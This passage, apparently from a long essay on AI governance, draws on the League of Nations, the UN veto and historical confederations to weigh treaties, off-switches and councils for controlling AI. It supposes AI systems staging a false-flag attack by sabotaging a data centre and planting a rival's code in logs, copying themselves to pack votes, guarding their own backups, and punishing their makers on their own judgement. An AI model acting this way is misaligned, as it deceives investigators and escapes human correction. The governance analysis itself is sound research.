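A penalty for staying out can make helping worthwhile. When the others join with probability 0.9, any penalty above 1.2 is enough. A penalty above 3 makes helping the better choice whatever the others do, so it also rules out the outcome in which nobody helps. Automatic penalties have worked on AI agents in experiments, but the program that applied them was stronger than every agent. Among equals, the members that had just fought the attacker would also have to punish the member that stayed out. Each would lose something by punishing it, so each would prefer to leave the job to the others.

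If the attacker is so strong that all three bystanders must help to defeat it, one bystander's help matters whenever both of the others join. If each of them joins with probability 0.9, the chance that both do is 0.81, so helping brings an expected gain of 8.1 and nobody gains by leaving the work to others. But a single refusal would now lose the war, so the attacker has to bribe or frighten only one bystander. If the attacker could beat all the others together, helping would only add to the losses.

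Suppose instead that the strongest party is a bystander, and that its help is both necessary and sufficient to save the victim. It will help if it values the victim's survival as much as the example assumes, and the others don't need to act. The weaker members are then safe from one another as long as the strongest party is willing to protect them, but they have no protection if the strongest party attacks them.

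### The League of Nations

After the First World War, the victors wrote a promise of collective security into the Covenant of the League of Nations, but the United States Senate rejected membership. *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, published by the Office of the Historian, required members to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the result before going to war. It did not ban war completely. If the Council, not counting the parties to the dispute, failed to reach a unanimous view, members could still take whatever action they thought necessary.

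Under Article 16, going to war in breach of these rules counted as an act of war against every other member, and the others had to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with the attacker immediately. Military action was less certain, because the Council could only recommend how many troops, ships and aircraft each member should send.

In October 1921 the League's Assembly weakened even the economic part. *Economic Sanctions and International Security* describes nineteen "interpretative and qualifying resolutions", and Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions* reproduces them from a 1935 newspaper. The resolutions let each member decide for itself whether another had broken the Covenant. An attack no longer put the attacker at war with every other member, but only entitled them to declare war. The Council would recommend a date for starting economic pressure and could let some members delay.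 The pressure would start mildly, and members would cut off food only as a last resort. The Assembly meant these rules to apply only until governments ratified formal amendments to Article 16, but most of the amendments never came into force.

In the example, this is like letting each bystander decide whether an attack has happened. A bystander that would rather not lose the 3 can say that it saw no attack, and it won't have broken its promise. *Defining International Aggression* includes an assessment that the League's guarantees were too uncertain for threatened states to rely on them and give up arms.

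On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in northern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the Japanese army used the explosion as an excuse to occupy the region. China appealed to the League. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 for a Japanese withdrawal, but Japan cast the one vote against, which was enough to block the decision under the article China had invoked. A commission of inquiry reached Manchuria the following April, by which time Japan had set up a puppet state there. The Assembly accepted the commission's findings in February 1933, seventeen months after the explosion. Japan kept Manchuria and gave notice that it would leave the League.

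The League never formally found that Japan had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, so Article 16 did not apply. Kissinger adds in *Diplomacy* that the League had no machinery for sanctions at the time. Members had a formal duty but no prepared plan, and few of them wanted to pay for one during an economic depression. An AI system could copy the Japanese officers by damaging one of its own data centres and planting a rival's code in the logs, and it would need to confuse the investigators for only a few days.

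The League acted much faster four years later, when Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Within four days the Council had found Italy in breach. About fifty members agreed, and most of them applied sanctions from 18 November. They banned arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped buying Italian goods, and stopped selling Italy certain materials, including rubber, tin, nickel, scrap iron and transport animals. The sanctions did not cover oil, coal or steel, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

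Oil was the most important omission from the sanctions, because Italy had almost none and its army depended on trucks and aircraft. One argument against an oil embargo was that American companies could supply Italy instead. Another was that an effective embargo might start a war. Mussolini had warned that he would treat it as an act of war, and the British navy would have done most of the fighting in the Mediterranean. Geopolx's *Collective Security* stresses a third reason, that Britain and France wanted Italy on their side against Germany. In December their foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. The plan leaked, the British minister resigned in the uproar, and the League kept postponing a decision on oil. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital in May 1936. The League lifted its sanctions in July, but Italy still moved closer to Germany.

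The League of Nations (1936) wrote in a handbook published during Italy's war in Ethiopia that it "has not failed in its duty". This was nearly true in a narrow sense, because the League had identified the attacker and most members had done what it asked. The response failed because the members that would have borne most of the burden of a stronger one had other plans for Italy. They stopped short of an oil embargo, which Mussolini reportedly later told Hitler would have forced him to withdraw from Ethiopia within a week.

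The League last made such a finding against the Soviet Union, which attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. The Council expelled the Soviet Union two weeks later, but this did not stop the Soviet army, and Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory the following March.

### The veto and its two exceptions

The founders of the United Nations tried to correct these faults in 1945. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The Council decides whether an attack has happened and can order every member to apply sanctions. The Charter also expected members to sign special agreements making troops available to the Council, but no government ever did. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* observes that the larger powers have always kept a way out and have never accepted a strong international army that they did not control.

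Five members can veto any such decision: the United States, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), China, Britain and France. The veto kept the strongest states inside the organisation and meant that the other members had no duty to start a world war against one of them. But it also means the Council cannot act against any of the five, or against a state that one of them protects. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed the resolution that condemned the invasion. A few days later 141 countries condemned it in the General Assembly, which has no power to order states to act. Many governments armed Ukraine or imposed sanctions on Russia, but each decided for itself how much to do.

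The Council has authorised a large war against an invading state only twice. The first was after North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union would have vetoed any action, but its delegate had been boycotting the Council since January in a dispute over who should hold China's seat. The Council condemned the invasion the same day, and on 27 June it recommended that members help South Korea. President Truman had already ordered American aircraft and ships into action, and he had troops close by in Japan. Fifteen other countries eventually sent combat forces, but Americans and South Koreans did most of the fighting. The Soviet delegate returned in August, which ended the Council's part in running the war. The UN forces saved South Korea, but China entered the war when they advanced towards its border. The fighting ended in 1953 close to where it had begun.

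The second case was Kuwait, which Iraq occupied on 2 August 1990. Within hours the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, and four days later it banned nearly all trade with Iraq. In November it authorised members to use force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out by the end of February.

Conditions for collective action against Iraq were nearly ideal. Iraq had invaded and annexed all of Kuwait, so the attacker was obvious. The Soviet Union wanted good relations with the West and did not protect Iraq, its former client. Kuwait's oil gave rich countries a direct interest in the outcome, and neighboring Saudi Arabia offered bases. Iraq stopped at the Saudi border and let the coalition gather for more than five months. The United States supplied most of the troops, and other governments, mainly Saudi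 Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid most of the American costs of about $61 billion.

The United States also rewarded and punished bystanders, which would be hard to do among equals. It cancelled about $7 billion of debt for Egypt, which sent troops, and cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against authorizing force. Both wars therefore resembled the case in which the strongest party is a bystander that wants to help. The United States could act through the Council in Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, and in 1990 because its rivals chose not to use their vetoes.

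Several equally strong AI systems would have no such leader. If one system did lead, the rest would need some other protection against it.

### Does collective security need trust?

Interest in collective security revived after the victory in Kuwait. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Trouble with Collective Security* (1995) also attributes the revival to the end of the Cold War balance and the Clinton administration's preference for working through the UN. A quotation from Earl Ravenal in Lagon's *The Illusions of Collective Security* suggests another explanation, that people can mistake a temporary coalition for a permanent system after a great war, when the victors are briefly united and everyone agrees on who the aggressors were.

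Charles and Clifford Kupchan made the main case for collective security in *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991). Under collective security, an attacker faces nearly every other state, rather than only those that feel endangered, as in ordinary balancing, and this should deter it better. Regular cooperation also lets peaceful states recognise one another and spend less on arms. If the system fails, the states in most danger can still band together, so the Kupchans thought members would end up no worse off than if they had never tried. They doubted that a large organisation could act quickly, and recommended that a small group of great powers take the lead, as in the Concert of Europe.

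John Mearsheimer, a leading critic, replied that collective security does not explain how states that fear one another learn to trust one another. Each member has to believe that almost all the others have given up conquest for good and will fight to defend it. He counted nine conditions that the system has to meet. For instance, its members must agree on who the attacker is, be willing to fight their friends, share the burden, and respond quickly. The response in Kuwait was slow, with help arriving months after the conquest. He thought that a system might cope with two aggressive great powers at once, but only with difficulty. In the example of the five systems, a second attacker would leave only two bystanders to defend the victim, and if the victim fell, the bystanders would no longer outnumber the attackers.

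Betts (1992), in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?*, worried that collective security could be dangerous not only if it failed but also if it worked. If every member joined every war, a local fight between two small parties would become a general one. A false alarm would also draw in every member.

Much of the argument is about what members do with their own defences while they rely on the system. The Kupchans' reassurance holds if members stay armed and can still find allies after the system fails. Mearsheimer fears that a member will have neglected both its arms and its alliances. Staying armed also has a drawback, because forces that can defeat a distant attacker can usually carry out an attack themselves. AI systems would probably be safer protecting their own hardware and backup copies first and treating outside help as a bonus.

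Game theory supports part of each side's case. *Realism Versus Neoliberalism* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1991) models a world with no central authority and finds that both a balance of power and collective security can be equilibria, meaning that no country gains by changing its behaviour alone. A balance of power does not guarantee that every country survives, so each must watch its share of total resources. Collective security protects every country, so each can try to grow richer even if others grow faster.

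But the collective security equilibrium is more fragile. It is not a strong equilibrium, meaning that a group of countries could gain by changing course together. For example, three of the five systems could agree to seize and divide what the other two own. It may also not be perfect, meaning that a country might prefer not to carry out its promised response once an attack happened. Niou and Ordeshook therefore think that institutions are very important for keeping it stable, by making peaceful cooperation too valuable for anyone to risk. AI systems that depended on one another's chips, power or research would have more reason to keep such a promise than self-sufficient systems would.

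Collective security is still debated. Toda Peace Institute's *The Case for Collective Security in Europe After the War in Ukraine* recommends it as more ambitious than a temporary alliance. Walt (2025), in *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*, describes the concept as under unprecedented strain.

### Letting the winner's own AI punish it

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, the risk researcher David Manheim (2026) proposes an arrangement that bystanders would not have to enforce. The paper considers companies and states that have agreed to limit the development of superintelligence. Whoever secretly breaks the agreement might gain an enormous advantage, so Manheim suggests a second, public agreement that anyone who gains by breaking the first should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence itself would enforce this. If it shared ordinary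 human ideas of fairness, it would recognise its makers' treachery and refuse to reward them, or even punish them. The second agreement would be so widely known that the makers could hardly keep it out of the system's training data.

This addresses two weaknesses of collective security. Bystanders don't have to give anything up to punish the violator, and the punishment works even if the violator has become stronger than everyone else, because it turns the source of the violator's strength against it.

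The penalty would have to be large, because a potential violator may doubt that it will be punished. If breaking the agreement is worth 100 to it and it sees a 50% chance of punishment, only a penalty above 200 will deter it. If it sees a 10% chance, the penalty must exceed 1,000, which may be more than it has to lose.

The violator can influence that probability, since it trains the judge. A company that has decided to break a treaty would presumably also try to build a system that obeys its owner and ignores other people's agreements. Manheim admits that this is possible but thinks it would be self-defeating, because the makers couldn't trust a system with no respect for commitments. They may disagree, since people who want power have often preferred loyal servants to fair ones, and a company in a race may simply hope for the best. Even a fair system would have to decide what counts as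 a breach, and the original agreement might be as vague as the Covenant. It would also punish people on its own judgement, and nobody could overrule it if it was wrong.

Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally. That seems enough to make it worth having, because it takes little effort and does not need everyone's consent. A developer that saw even a small chance of its own system turning against it would have one more reason to hesitate. The agreement would do much less to deter an AI system that acts for itself, since that system would be both the violator and the judge.

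### Many hands on the off-switch

A plan for "multi-sovereign" deterrence, also from 2026, relies on states. It builds on the threat to sabotage a rival's runaway AI project, but would organize deterrence through a shared institution. That institution would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few closely watched sites far from cities, develop AI systems there, monitor how members used them, and share the technology. A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary computing power.

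About 30 percent of members, acting together, could also trigger a remote off-switch for the chips. The low threshold is meant to prevent a deadlock like the one the plan cites, when a Russian veto blocked UN action over Syria's chemical weapons. A large enough minority could shut down a dangerous project even if most members refused to act, but a single state could not use the switch alone. In an extreme case, any state with the means could attack a site with missiles.

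An off-switch eases the bystanders' problem by reducing what they lose by helping. If it lowered that loss from 3 to 0.5, the three bystanders would defeat the attacker more than 99 percent of the time, provided they expected one another to act. The actual loss could be much larger, because the attacker might retaliate or the switch might also cut off services the bystanders needed.

The threshold involves a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose each of ten members has a 50 percent chance of recognising a real breach and a 5 percent chance of seeing one that isn't there.

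| Votes needed out of ten | Chance of acting on a real breach | Chance of acting on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 38% | About 3 in a million |

If members judge independently, the low threshold looks much better unless false alarms are extremely common or harmful. But if all ten asked copies of the same AI system to examine the evidence, they would be right or wrong together, and the chances would be 50 percent and 5 percent whatever the threshold. This is a serious risk because, under the plan, members would mostly use systems that the common body had built. Three members might also press the switch just to hold back a competitor.

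Everyone would give up control of their chips, and the leading state would lose the most. The plan would eventually allocate computing power partly by population and need, a bad deal for a country that already has most of it. In return, that country would get shared technology and relief from the race. If it refused, the plan calls for France, Britain and other European states to form a coalition and announce in advance which AI developments they would treat as a threat. Their response could escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, missile strikes.

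In 1935 Britain and France would not risk a war with Italy over oil. European governments seem unlikely to fire missiles at American data centres, though the plan's author expects them to become more willing as AI begins to automate its own development. An American government that doubted they would strike would have little reason to give way. The plan therefore offers the least protection at the start, when one state may already be far ahead and still controls its own chips.

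If the leading state did join, the common body would become the strongest party. The plan relies on the members' switches and missiles to restrain the body, and would limit what it could do with its own AI systems. These safeguards would work only if the members noticed an abuse in time and the switches still functioned. Besides answering attacks, the body would manage the members' most valuable resource every day. Because the members would keep their own armed forces, its success would depend on whether they continued to obey it in ordinary times.

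## Confederations: common institutions over members that keep their own forces

A confederation has to settle its members' everyday business while each member keeps the means to disobey. Nations, cities and states have formed many confederations. Of four well-documented ones, three ended with members fighting one another, though one of those three had first kept the peace for generations.

### Four unions and their rules

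The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were originally five nations in what is now New York State: the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca. *A security regime among democracies* (Crawford 1994) dates their League to 1450 and credits it with ending generations of war among them and keeping the peace for about 325 years. Hewitt's *A constitutional league of peace in the stone age of America* places the founding in the sixteenth century, which would still leave at least 175 years of peace. The nations passed down their rules by word of mouth. Murphy's *About the Iroquois Constitution* reproduces a version that the archaeologist Arthur Parker published in 1916. This version may tell us more about how later generations remembered the League than about how it worked in 1500.

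The thirteen American states governed themselves under the Articles of Confederation from 1781 to 1789. The Swiss cantons renewed a much older league by treaty in 1815. That same year, about forty German states, including Austria and Prussia, formed the German Confederation.

| | Haudenosaunee League | United States, 1781–89 | Switzerland, 1815–48 | German Confederation, 1815–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
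| Who commands force | Each nation has a war chief, and the warriors choose one of the five to lead a joint war | States raise troops at Congress's request | Cantons supply troops, and their assembly appoints a general | States supply troops, and their assembly appoints a commander |
| Who raises money | The nations | The states, when Congress asks | Mostly the cantons | The states |
| How members decide | Unanimity, reached in stages | Nine of 13 states on major matters, all 13 to change the rules | A majority of cantons, or three quarters for war and foreign alliances | A majority on most matters, unanimity on basic laws |
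| Who judges disputes | The council | A new court for each case | Arbitrators that the cantons choose | The assembly mediates, then a member state's high court rules |
| May members leave? | No, but all renew their pledge every five years | No | The treaty has no rule for it | No |

All four confederations depended on their members for their armies and most of their money. This shared dependence cannot explain why some stayed peaceful longer than others, but it does explain why a union could be peaceful and still fail. The American Congress requested 8 million dollars from the states for 1782, and by the end of the year they had paid only about a twentieth of it. Congress proposed a 5 percent import duty, but Rhode Island's refusal was enough to stop it. When armed farmers closed courts in Massachusetts in 1786, Congress could not pay for the troops it had voted to raise, so the state put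 down the revolt with a militia that merchants had financed.

### Agreeing in stages and choosing judges

The Haudenosaunee needed unanimity too, but they had a procedure for reaching it. In Parker's version, the Mohawk and Seneca chiefs first agreed on a decision, and the Oneida and Cayuga chiefs then considered the same question. The Onondaga chiefs confirmed the result if the two sides agreed and chose between them if they differed. They could also send back a decision that both sides supported, but had to accept it if both sides repeated it. The Mohawk could block any measure by protesting against it.

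Each nation's chiefs therefore had to settle their differences among themselves before the nation spoke, and a neutral group could break a tie. The women of certain families chose the chiefs and could have them removed after three warnings, so a chief who joined a reckless decision risked losing his title. In an emergency that threatened all the nations, the chiefs had to put the question to the people.

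The American states had a procedure for choosing judges, and neither side in a dispute could control it. If two states could not agree on who should hear their dispute, Congress named three people from each of the thirteen states. The two sides took turns striking names until 13 of the 39 were left, and Congress then drew seven to nine of those by lot. Any five of them could decide the case. A rule like this would have given Athens and Sparta a way to choose judges, since they had promised to arbitrate but are not known to have agreed on who would judge.

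Connecticut and Pennsylvania both claimed the Wyoming Valley, where their settlers had fought on and off since 1769. In 1782 the two states agreed on a panel without needing the draw. Five judges heard the case at Trenton and ruled unanimously for Pennsylvania. Connecticut accepted the loss, though Congress had no means of enforcing the ruling. Accepting it was easier because the valley was distant and Connecticut kept a claim to land further west, which Congress later recognised. The court did not decide who owned the farms, and fighting between settlers and Pennsylvania resumed in 1784. No other case of its kind reached a judgment under the Articles, so the record of compliance consists of this one case.

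### How three of them broke

The American Revolution divided the Haudenosaunee because each nation had its own ties to outsiders. In early 1777, after an epidemic had killed several chiefs, the Onondaga put out the League's council fire, and each nation or village chose for itself what to do. Most Mohawk, Seneca, Cayuga and Onondaga warriors supported Britain. Most of the Oneida supported the Americans, as did most of the Tuscarora, a sixth nation that had joined in the early eighteenth century. Haudenosaunee warriors fought one another at Oriskany that August.

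The Swiss divided over religion and over how much power to give their common institutions. After armed volunteers from liberal cantons twice tried to overthrow the government of Lucerne, seven Catholic cantons formed a separate defensive league, the Sonderbund, in 1845. The treaty of 1815 banned alliances that harmed the Confederation or other cantons, but for two years the Sonderbund's opponents lacked the assembly majority to act against it. An election in St Gallen then gave them their twelfth vote of 22. The assembly ordered the Sonderbund to dissolve and sent about 100,000 troops against it in November 1847. The war lasted less than four weeks and killed about 100 people.

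The German Confederation's members promised never to make war on one another, and they kept that promise for half a century. Austria and Prussia were much stronger than the rest, and the assembly could do little when those two disagreed. In April 1866 Prussia secretly allied with Italy against Austria. In June its troops entered Holstein, which Austria was administering. Austria asked the assembly to mobilise the other members' troops, and the motion passed nine to six. Prussia declared the Confederation dissolved and defeated Austria and its allies within seven weeks.

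### What separates the peaceful years from the wars

The Swiss war of 1847 and the German war of 1866 both followed a majority vote to act against a minority. The American Congress never ordered an attack on a state, and the Haudenosaunee council could act only when the nations agreed. When they failed to agree in 1777, each nation chose its own course, and they came to fight each other because of the war between Britain and the American colonies. A rule that lets a majority of members use force against the rest gives the minority a reason to arm. But without some such rule, members cannot promise to protect one another from attack by a fellow member.

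Private alliances preceded all three breakdowns. The seven cantons allied with one another and received Austrian money and weapons, Prussia allied with Italy, and the Haudenosaunee nations allied with Britain or the United States. The American states made no such alliances while the Articles were in force. The Swiss and German treaties both banned these alliances, so a written ban was not enough. Among AI systems, there might be no agreement to ban, because copies of one model can act as a bloc without making one.

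The balance of strength among members seems to have determined how much damage a breakdown did. The Swiss majority was so much stronger than the Sonderbund that the war ended quickly. In Germany, Prussia lost the vote but was strong enough to win the war. A vote could not have bound Prussia unless it expected to do better by obeying than by fighting.

Four chosen cases cannot prove any of this. If two of the unions stayed peaceful and two went to war, a feature unrelated to peace, which each union is equally likely to have or lack, has a one in eight chance of perfectly separating the two groups. With five such independent features, the chance that at least one does so is 49 percent. The sorting is also debatable, because the Haudenosaunee could count as a success for how long their peace lasted or a failure for how it ended. The American union lasted only eight years under the Articles,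 and Britain still held forts on its territory, which gave the states a reason to stay together.

The Haudenosaunee peace also did not extend to everyone. Their law required them to invite outside nations three times to accept the Great Peace, and to conquer those that still refused. Conquered peoples had no voice in the council. In 1649 the League's warriors broke up the neighbouring Wendat confederacy. People would have reason to worry about a confederation of AI systems that kept peace among its members equally well but treated outsiders as the League did.

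### A larger sample

Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, tested whether the design of a common institution affects disputes between its members. Earlier statistical studies had found that shared membership in international organisations made disputes less likely, made them more likely or had no effect, depending on the method. Boehmer and his colleagues suspected that these studies had mixed very different bodies together, so they sorted 297 organisations by structure. They rated 198 as minimal, with little more than meetings and a secretariat; 52 as structured, with officials who carry out policy; and 47 as interventionist, with ways to mediate, arbitrate or put pressure on members.

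They then compared pairs of states and the military disputes between them. In their theory, only organisations with a security mandate and the most developed structures should make much difference, and their initial tests supported this. They controlled for how involved each country was in world affairs, because active countries join more organisations and also get into more disputes. This control doesn't rule out the possibility that states that already mean to live in peace may be more willing to build strong institutions. Fortna faced the same difficulty with ceasefires.

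*The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration* (Shannon, Morey and Boehmke, 2010) examined how long disputes between states lasted from 1950 to 2000. Disputes were shorter between states that belonged to more of the same organisations. Organisations built to ease commitment problems shortened disputes, whereas those that could only supply information had no effect. This later finding is consistent with Powell's view that commitment problems are harder to solve than information problems. Most of these organisations were much looser than a confederation, so the results are indirect evidence about closer unions. But they suggest that AI systems would gain less from a common body that only published facts than from one that could also make promises harder to break.

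Boehmer and colleagues also warn that a mediator that cares only about avoiding a fight has a reason to tell each side whatever will calm it down, so neither side should believe it. Researchers have shown that a mediator with a known bias can be more convincing, because its advice is credible when it goes against the side it favors. Developers might be tempted to train a common AI mediator to prevent conflict above all else. If that mediator told A that B was stronger than it looked, A would have good reason to ignore the claim.

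### A treasury and a court for AI systems

For AI systems that act for themselves, keeping their own forces would mean keeping control of their chips, copies and means of attack. A common body would need computing power for its inspections and hearings, much as Congress needed money. If it depended on yearly contributions, a member that planned to cheat could withhold its share and stop the inspections just when they were most useful. The founders could instead give the body enough chips at the start to run for several years. They would have to keep that stock small enough that the body could monitor its members but not rule them.

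The American way of choosing judges could work well for AI systems, since each party could strike the candidates it trusted least before the judges were drawn at random from the rest. But it assumes the candidates are independent. If all 39 ran on the same model, striking 26 of them would change nothing, and whoever had planted a bias in the model would win no matter which candidates were drawn. The parties would need candidates from many developers, and probably some humans.

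### Votes for parties that can copy themselves

One vote per member is the simplest rule, but AI systems could easily get around it by copying themselves. Suppose A, B and C have one vote each. A makes two copies of itself, gives them new names and has them apply for membership. If they get in, A controls three votes out of five. The Soviet Union did something similar on a small scale in 1945, when it obtained separate United Nations seats for Ukraine and Belarus, which it ruled, and so had three votes in the General Assembly.

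Ideally, all copies that pursue the same goals would count as one party. But nobody can yet read a system's goals reliably, and A could retrain its copies just enough to make them look independent. The Haudenosaunee rules avoided this problem by fixing the number of votes. Only holders of the League's fifty or so titles could vote, and those titles stayed in certain families forever. Foreigners whom a nation adopted had no vote, regardless of their number. Murphy's text explains that newcomers who did not know the League's traditions might endanger its peace. A similar rule for AI systems would stop A from packing the council, but it would also exclude powerful new systems that really were independent, and those systems might use force because they could not vote.

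Members could instead weight votes by computing power, so copies would add no votes unless they brought more chips. Suppose A has 40 units, B has 35 and C has 25, and a majority of units decides. Any two can outvote the third, so all three have equal influence despite their different weights. If A acquires another 21 units, it holds 61 out of 121 and wins every vote alone. It could then forbid the others to expand. Because each new chip would add votes as well as strength, this rule would encourage the race that a confederation is supposed to calm. One advantage is that members would want to declare their chips rather than hide them.

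When voting shares are fixed, members can't gain votes by growing, but a weak member can still trade its votes to a stronger one. Suppose the founders permanently give A 40 votes, B 35 and C 25. C later shrinks to a single unit of computing power but keeps its 25 votes. A offers C two units a year to vote as instructed, which triples C's resources and gives A control of 65 percent of the votes. English landowners once controlled seats in Parliament in much the same way, through boroughs with hardly any inhabitants. Fixed shares can also leave the strongest member permanently outvoted. Prussia had one of the 17 votes in the German council that decided against it in 1866, and its army was strong enough for it to ignore the result.

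Under unanimity, the number of votes a member holds hardly matters, because one is enough to block a proposal. The danger is that a member will sell its consent. Suppose five parties could adopt a better inspection system worth 10 to each of them, but C refuses unless each of the others pays it 8. Paying still leaves each of them better off by 2, so C may end up with 42, its own 10 plus 32 in payments. If D makes the same demand, the remaining three would each have to pay 16 for something worth 10, and the inspection system fails even though everyone wanted it.

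Combining two rules makes each harder to exploit. If a decision needed a majority of both founding shares and computing power, A could not win alone by buying chips, or by buying C's votes unless it also had most of the computing power. The European Union uses a similar double test for many of its laws, which need the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. More proposals fail under a double test, so the parties would have to decide in advance what happens when nothing passes.

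### What a member takes when it leaves

A canton that left the Swiss confederation would have taken its land and soldiers with it. An AI system that left a confederation would also take copies of any models the others had shared, and whatever it had learned about their weaknesses. The others could limit the loss by keeping shared models on common computers and giving members only remote access, which would end when a member left. Similarly, a Haudenosaunee chief who left the League forfeited his title, which stayed with the nations.

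None of the four confederations gave members a right to leave whenever they chose, so we cannot learn from them whether such a right would have prevented war. In Parker's version of the Haudenosaunee law, a nation that tried to dissolve the League was guilty of treason, and the others would drive it out if it ignored their warnings. Yet every five years the chiefs and people met to ask whether all the nations still wanted to belong, and if any refused to renew the pledge, the law dissolved for everyone. An unhappy nation could object peacefully at these meetings, and the others had a strong reason to deal with its complaint in time. But in a union that most members badly needed, the same rule would give a single holdout great leverage over the rest.

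Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how an agreement to restrict AI training should end. The parties are states, and the example assumes that China and all NATO members have signed. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. Most let members withdraw, but none stated the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty could end. States have used the right to withdraw and quarrelled about it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its departure.

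Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not then agree on its proposals, they could extend the deal by two years or let it lapse. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so signatories could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one.

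Like any fixed end date, this one could encourage developers to prepare for a race, as Finke acknowledges. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty let any member end it in 1936 or later by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice at the first opportunity. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a long minimum term than for a deal that nobody may leave.

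A longer notice period helps the members who stay and hurts the one who leaves. Four months may be short enough for the leaver to keep up with an outsider, but it gives the other members little time to respond to the leaver itself. A year gives them more time, but they could use it to attack before the leaver grew stronger. A member that expected such an attack would have a strong reason to break the agreement in secret instead of announcing its departure. Notice is safest when leaving changes the balance of power slowly. Britain gave notice in 2017 and left the European Union almost three years later without anyone fearing a war, but none of the other members thought its departure would let Britain dominate them.

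### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies these choices to the United States and China. It would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than developers used for leading open models in 2025, and require large groups of chips to stay in monitored sites. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the two governments, would set policy and oversee a technical body. Every new decision would need both governments' consent, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The two would also pay for the coalition's regular budget.

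Unanimity makes sense here, because no AI treaty could work without both countries and neither would let the other outvote it. But like the German Confederation, this council would depend on agreement between its two strongest members, and it would have nobody like the Onondaga to choose between them when they disagreed. Either government could also leave the council unable to fund its work by refusing to pay, as the American states did.

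The design is weakest in how it handles disputes. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a member would have five days to answer an inquiry, and the Council could serve as a neutral arbitrator. But if the dispute were between the United States and China, the Council would consist of the two sides. The Council must also approve short-notice inspections, and if its consensus rule applies to them, a suspected government could block an inspection of itself. Japan similarly used its vote to stop the League of Nations' Council from ordering it out of Manchuria. A panel of outsiders that both governments chose by striking names and drawing lots would be better, though each government would still have to decide whether to obey it.

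Deadlock would also do more harm than it did in the historical cases, because the limit on computing would have to keep falling to stay equally strict. The draft estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about 15 months a training run at the legal limit could produce a system that would take four times as much computing today. The head of the technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so either government could let the limit weaken by withholding approval.

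The draft tries to slow this erosion by restricting research into better training methods. It could also lower the limit by two thirds every year unless both governments voted to keep it, so that a veto in the Council would no longer loosen the agreement. The limit might become too strict if progress slowed, but both governments would then have a reason to vote for a change.

A defender could reply that the MIRI draft does not depend much on the Council. Each government would keep checking the other with its own satellites and spies, as in the nuclear treaties. In an extreme case, a member could attack a site where someone was building superintelligence, and the Council would review the attack afterward. The INF treaty had no neutral judge either, and both sides destroyed their missiles. But Russia later violated that treaty, and years of argument did not undo the violation. Even one violation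 of the MIRI draft might have irreversible results, so there would be far less time for argument.

The rules for leaving have a similar problem. A government would have to give 12 months' notice, and MIRI's proposal would let the Council and the technical body use that time to make sure the government could not build superintelligence after it left. This would require the government's cooperation. A government that was leaving because it wanted superintelligence would presumably refuse, and the chips would still be on its territory, protected by its army.

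## Merging: handing force to a single joint system

A government that keeps its army and its chips can leave any union. The parties to a union could prevent this by building a joint enforcer and giving up the means to resist it. No party could then gain by breaking the deal, even if it had grown much faster than the rest since signing. But the parties would have no remedy if the enforcer turned out to be biased, faulty or under a rival's control. Only states and armed groups have tried merging their forces so far. In versions involving AI, the parties are developers, governments or AI systems that act for themselves.

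### How far the American states went

The Constitution that replaced the Articles of Confederation in 1789 let Congress tax people directly and raise its own army and navy. The states could not make treaties and needed Congress's consent to keep warships or regular troops in peacetime. But they kept their militias, part-time forces of ordinary citizens, and appointed the officers. Congress could call out the militias to enforce its laws, put down revolts and repel invasions.

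James Madison, one of the Constitution's main authors, estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that nearly half a million militiamen could oppose it. According to *A model of contestational federalism*, the founders wanted the federal and state governments to be able to check each other, and applied this idea to military power in the Second Amendment.

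In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Daniel Deudney argues that the American union was neither a state nor a system of states from 1787 to 1861. Its central government had no monopoly on legitimate force, but its member states had too little independence to count as separate powers. He connects this design to a republican tradition that feared both war between states and despotism at home. A single strong ruler would protect people from war but expose them to despotism.

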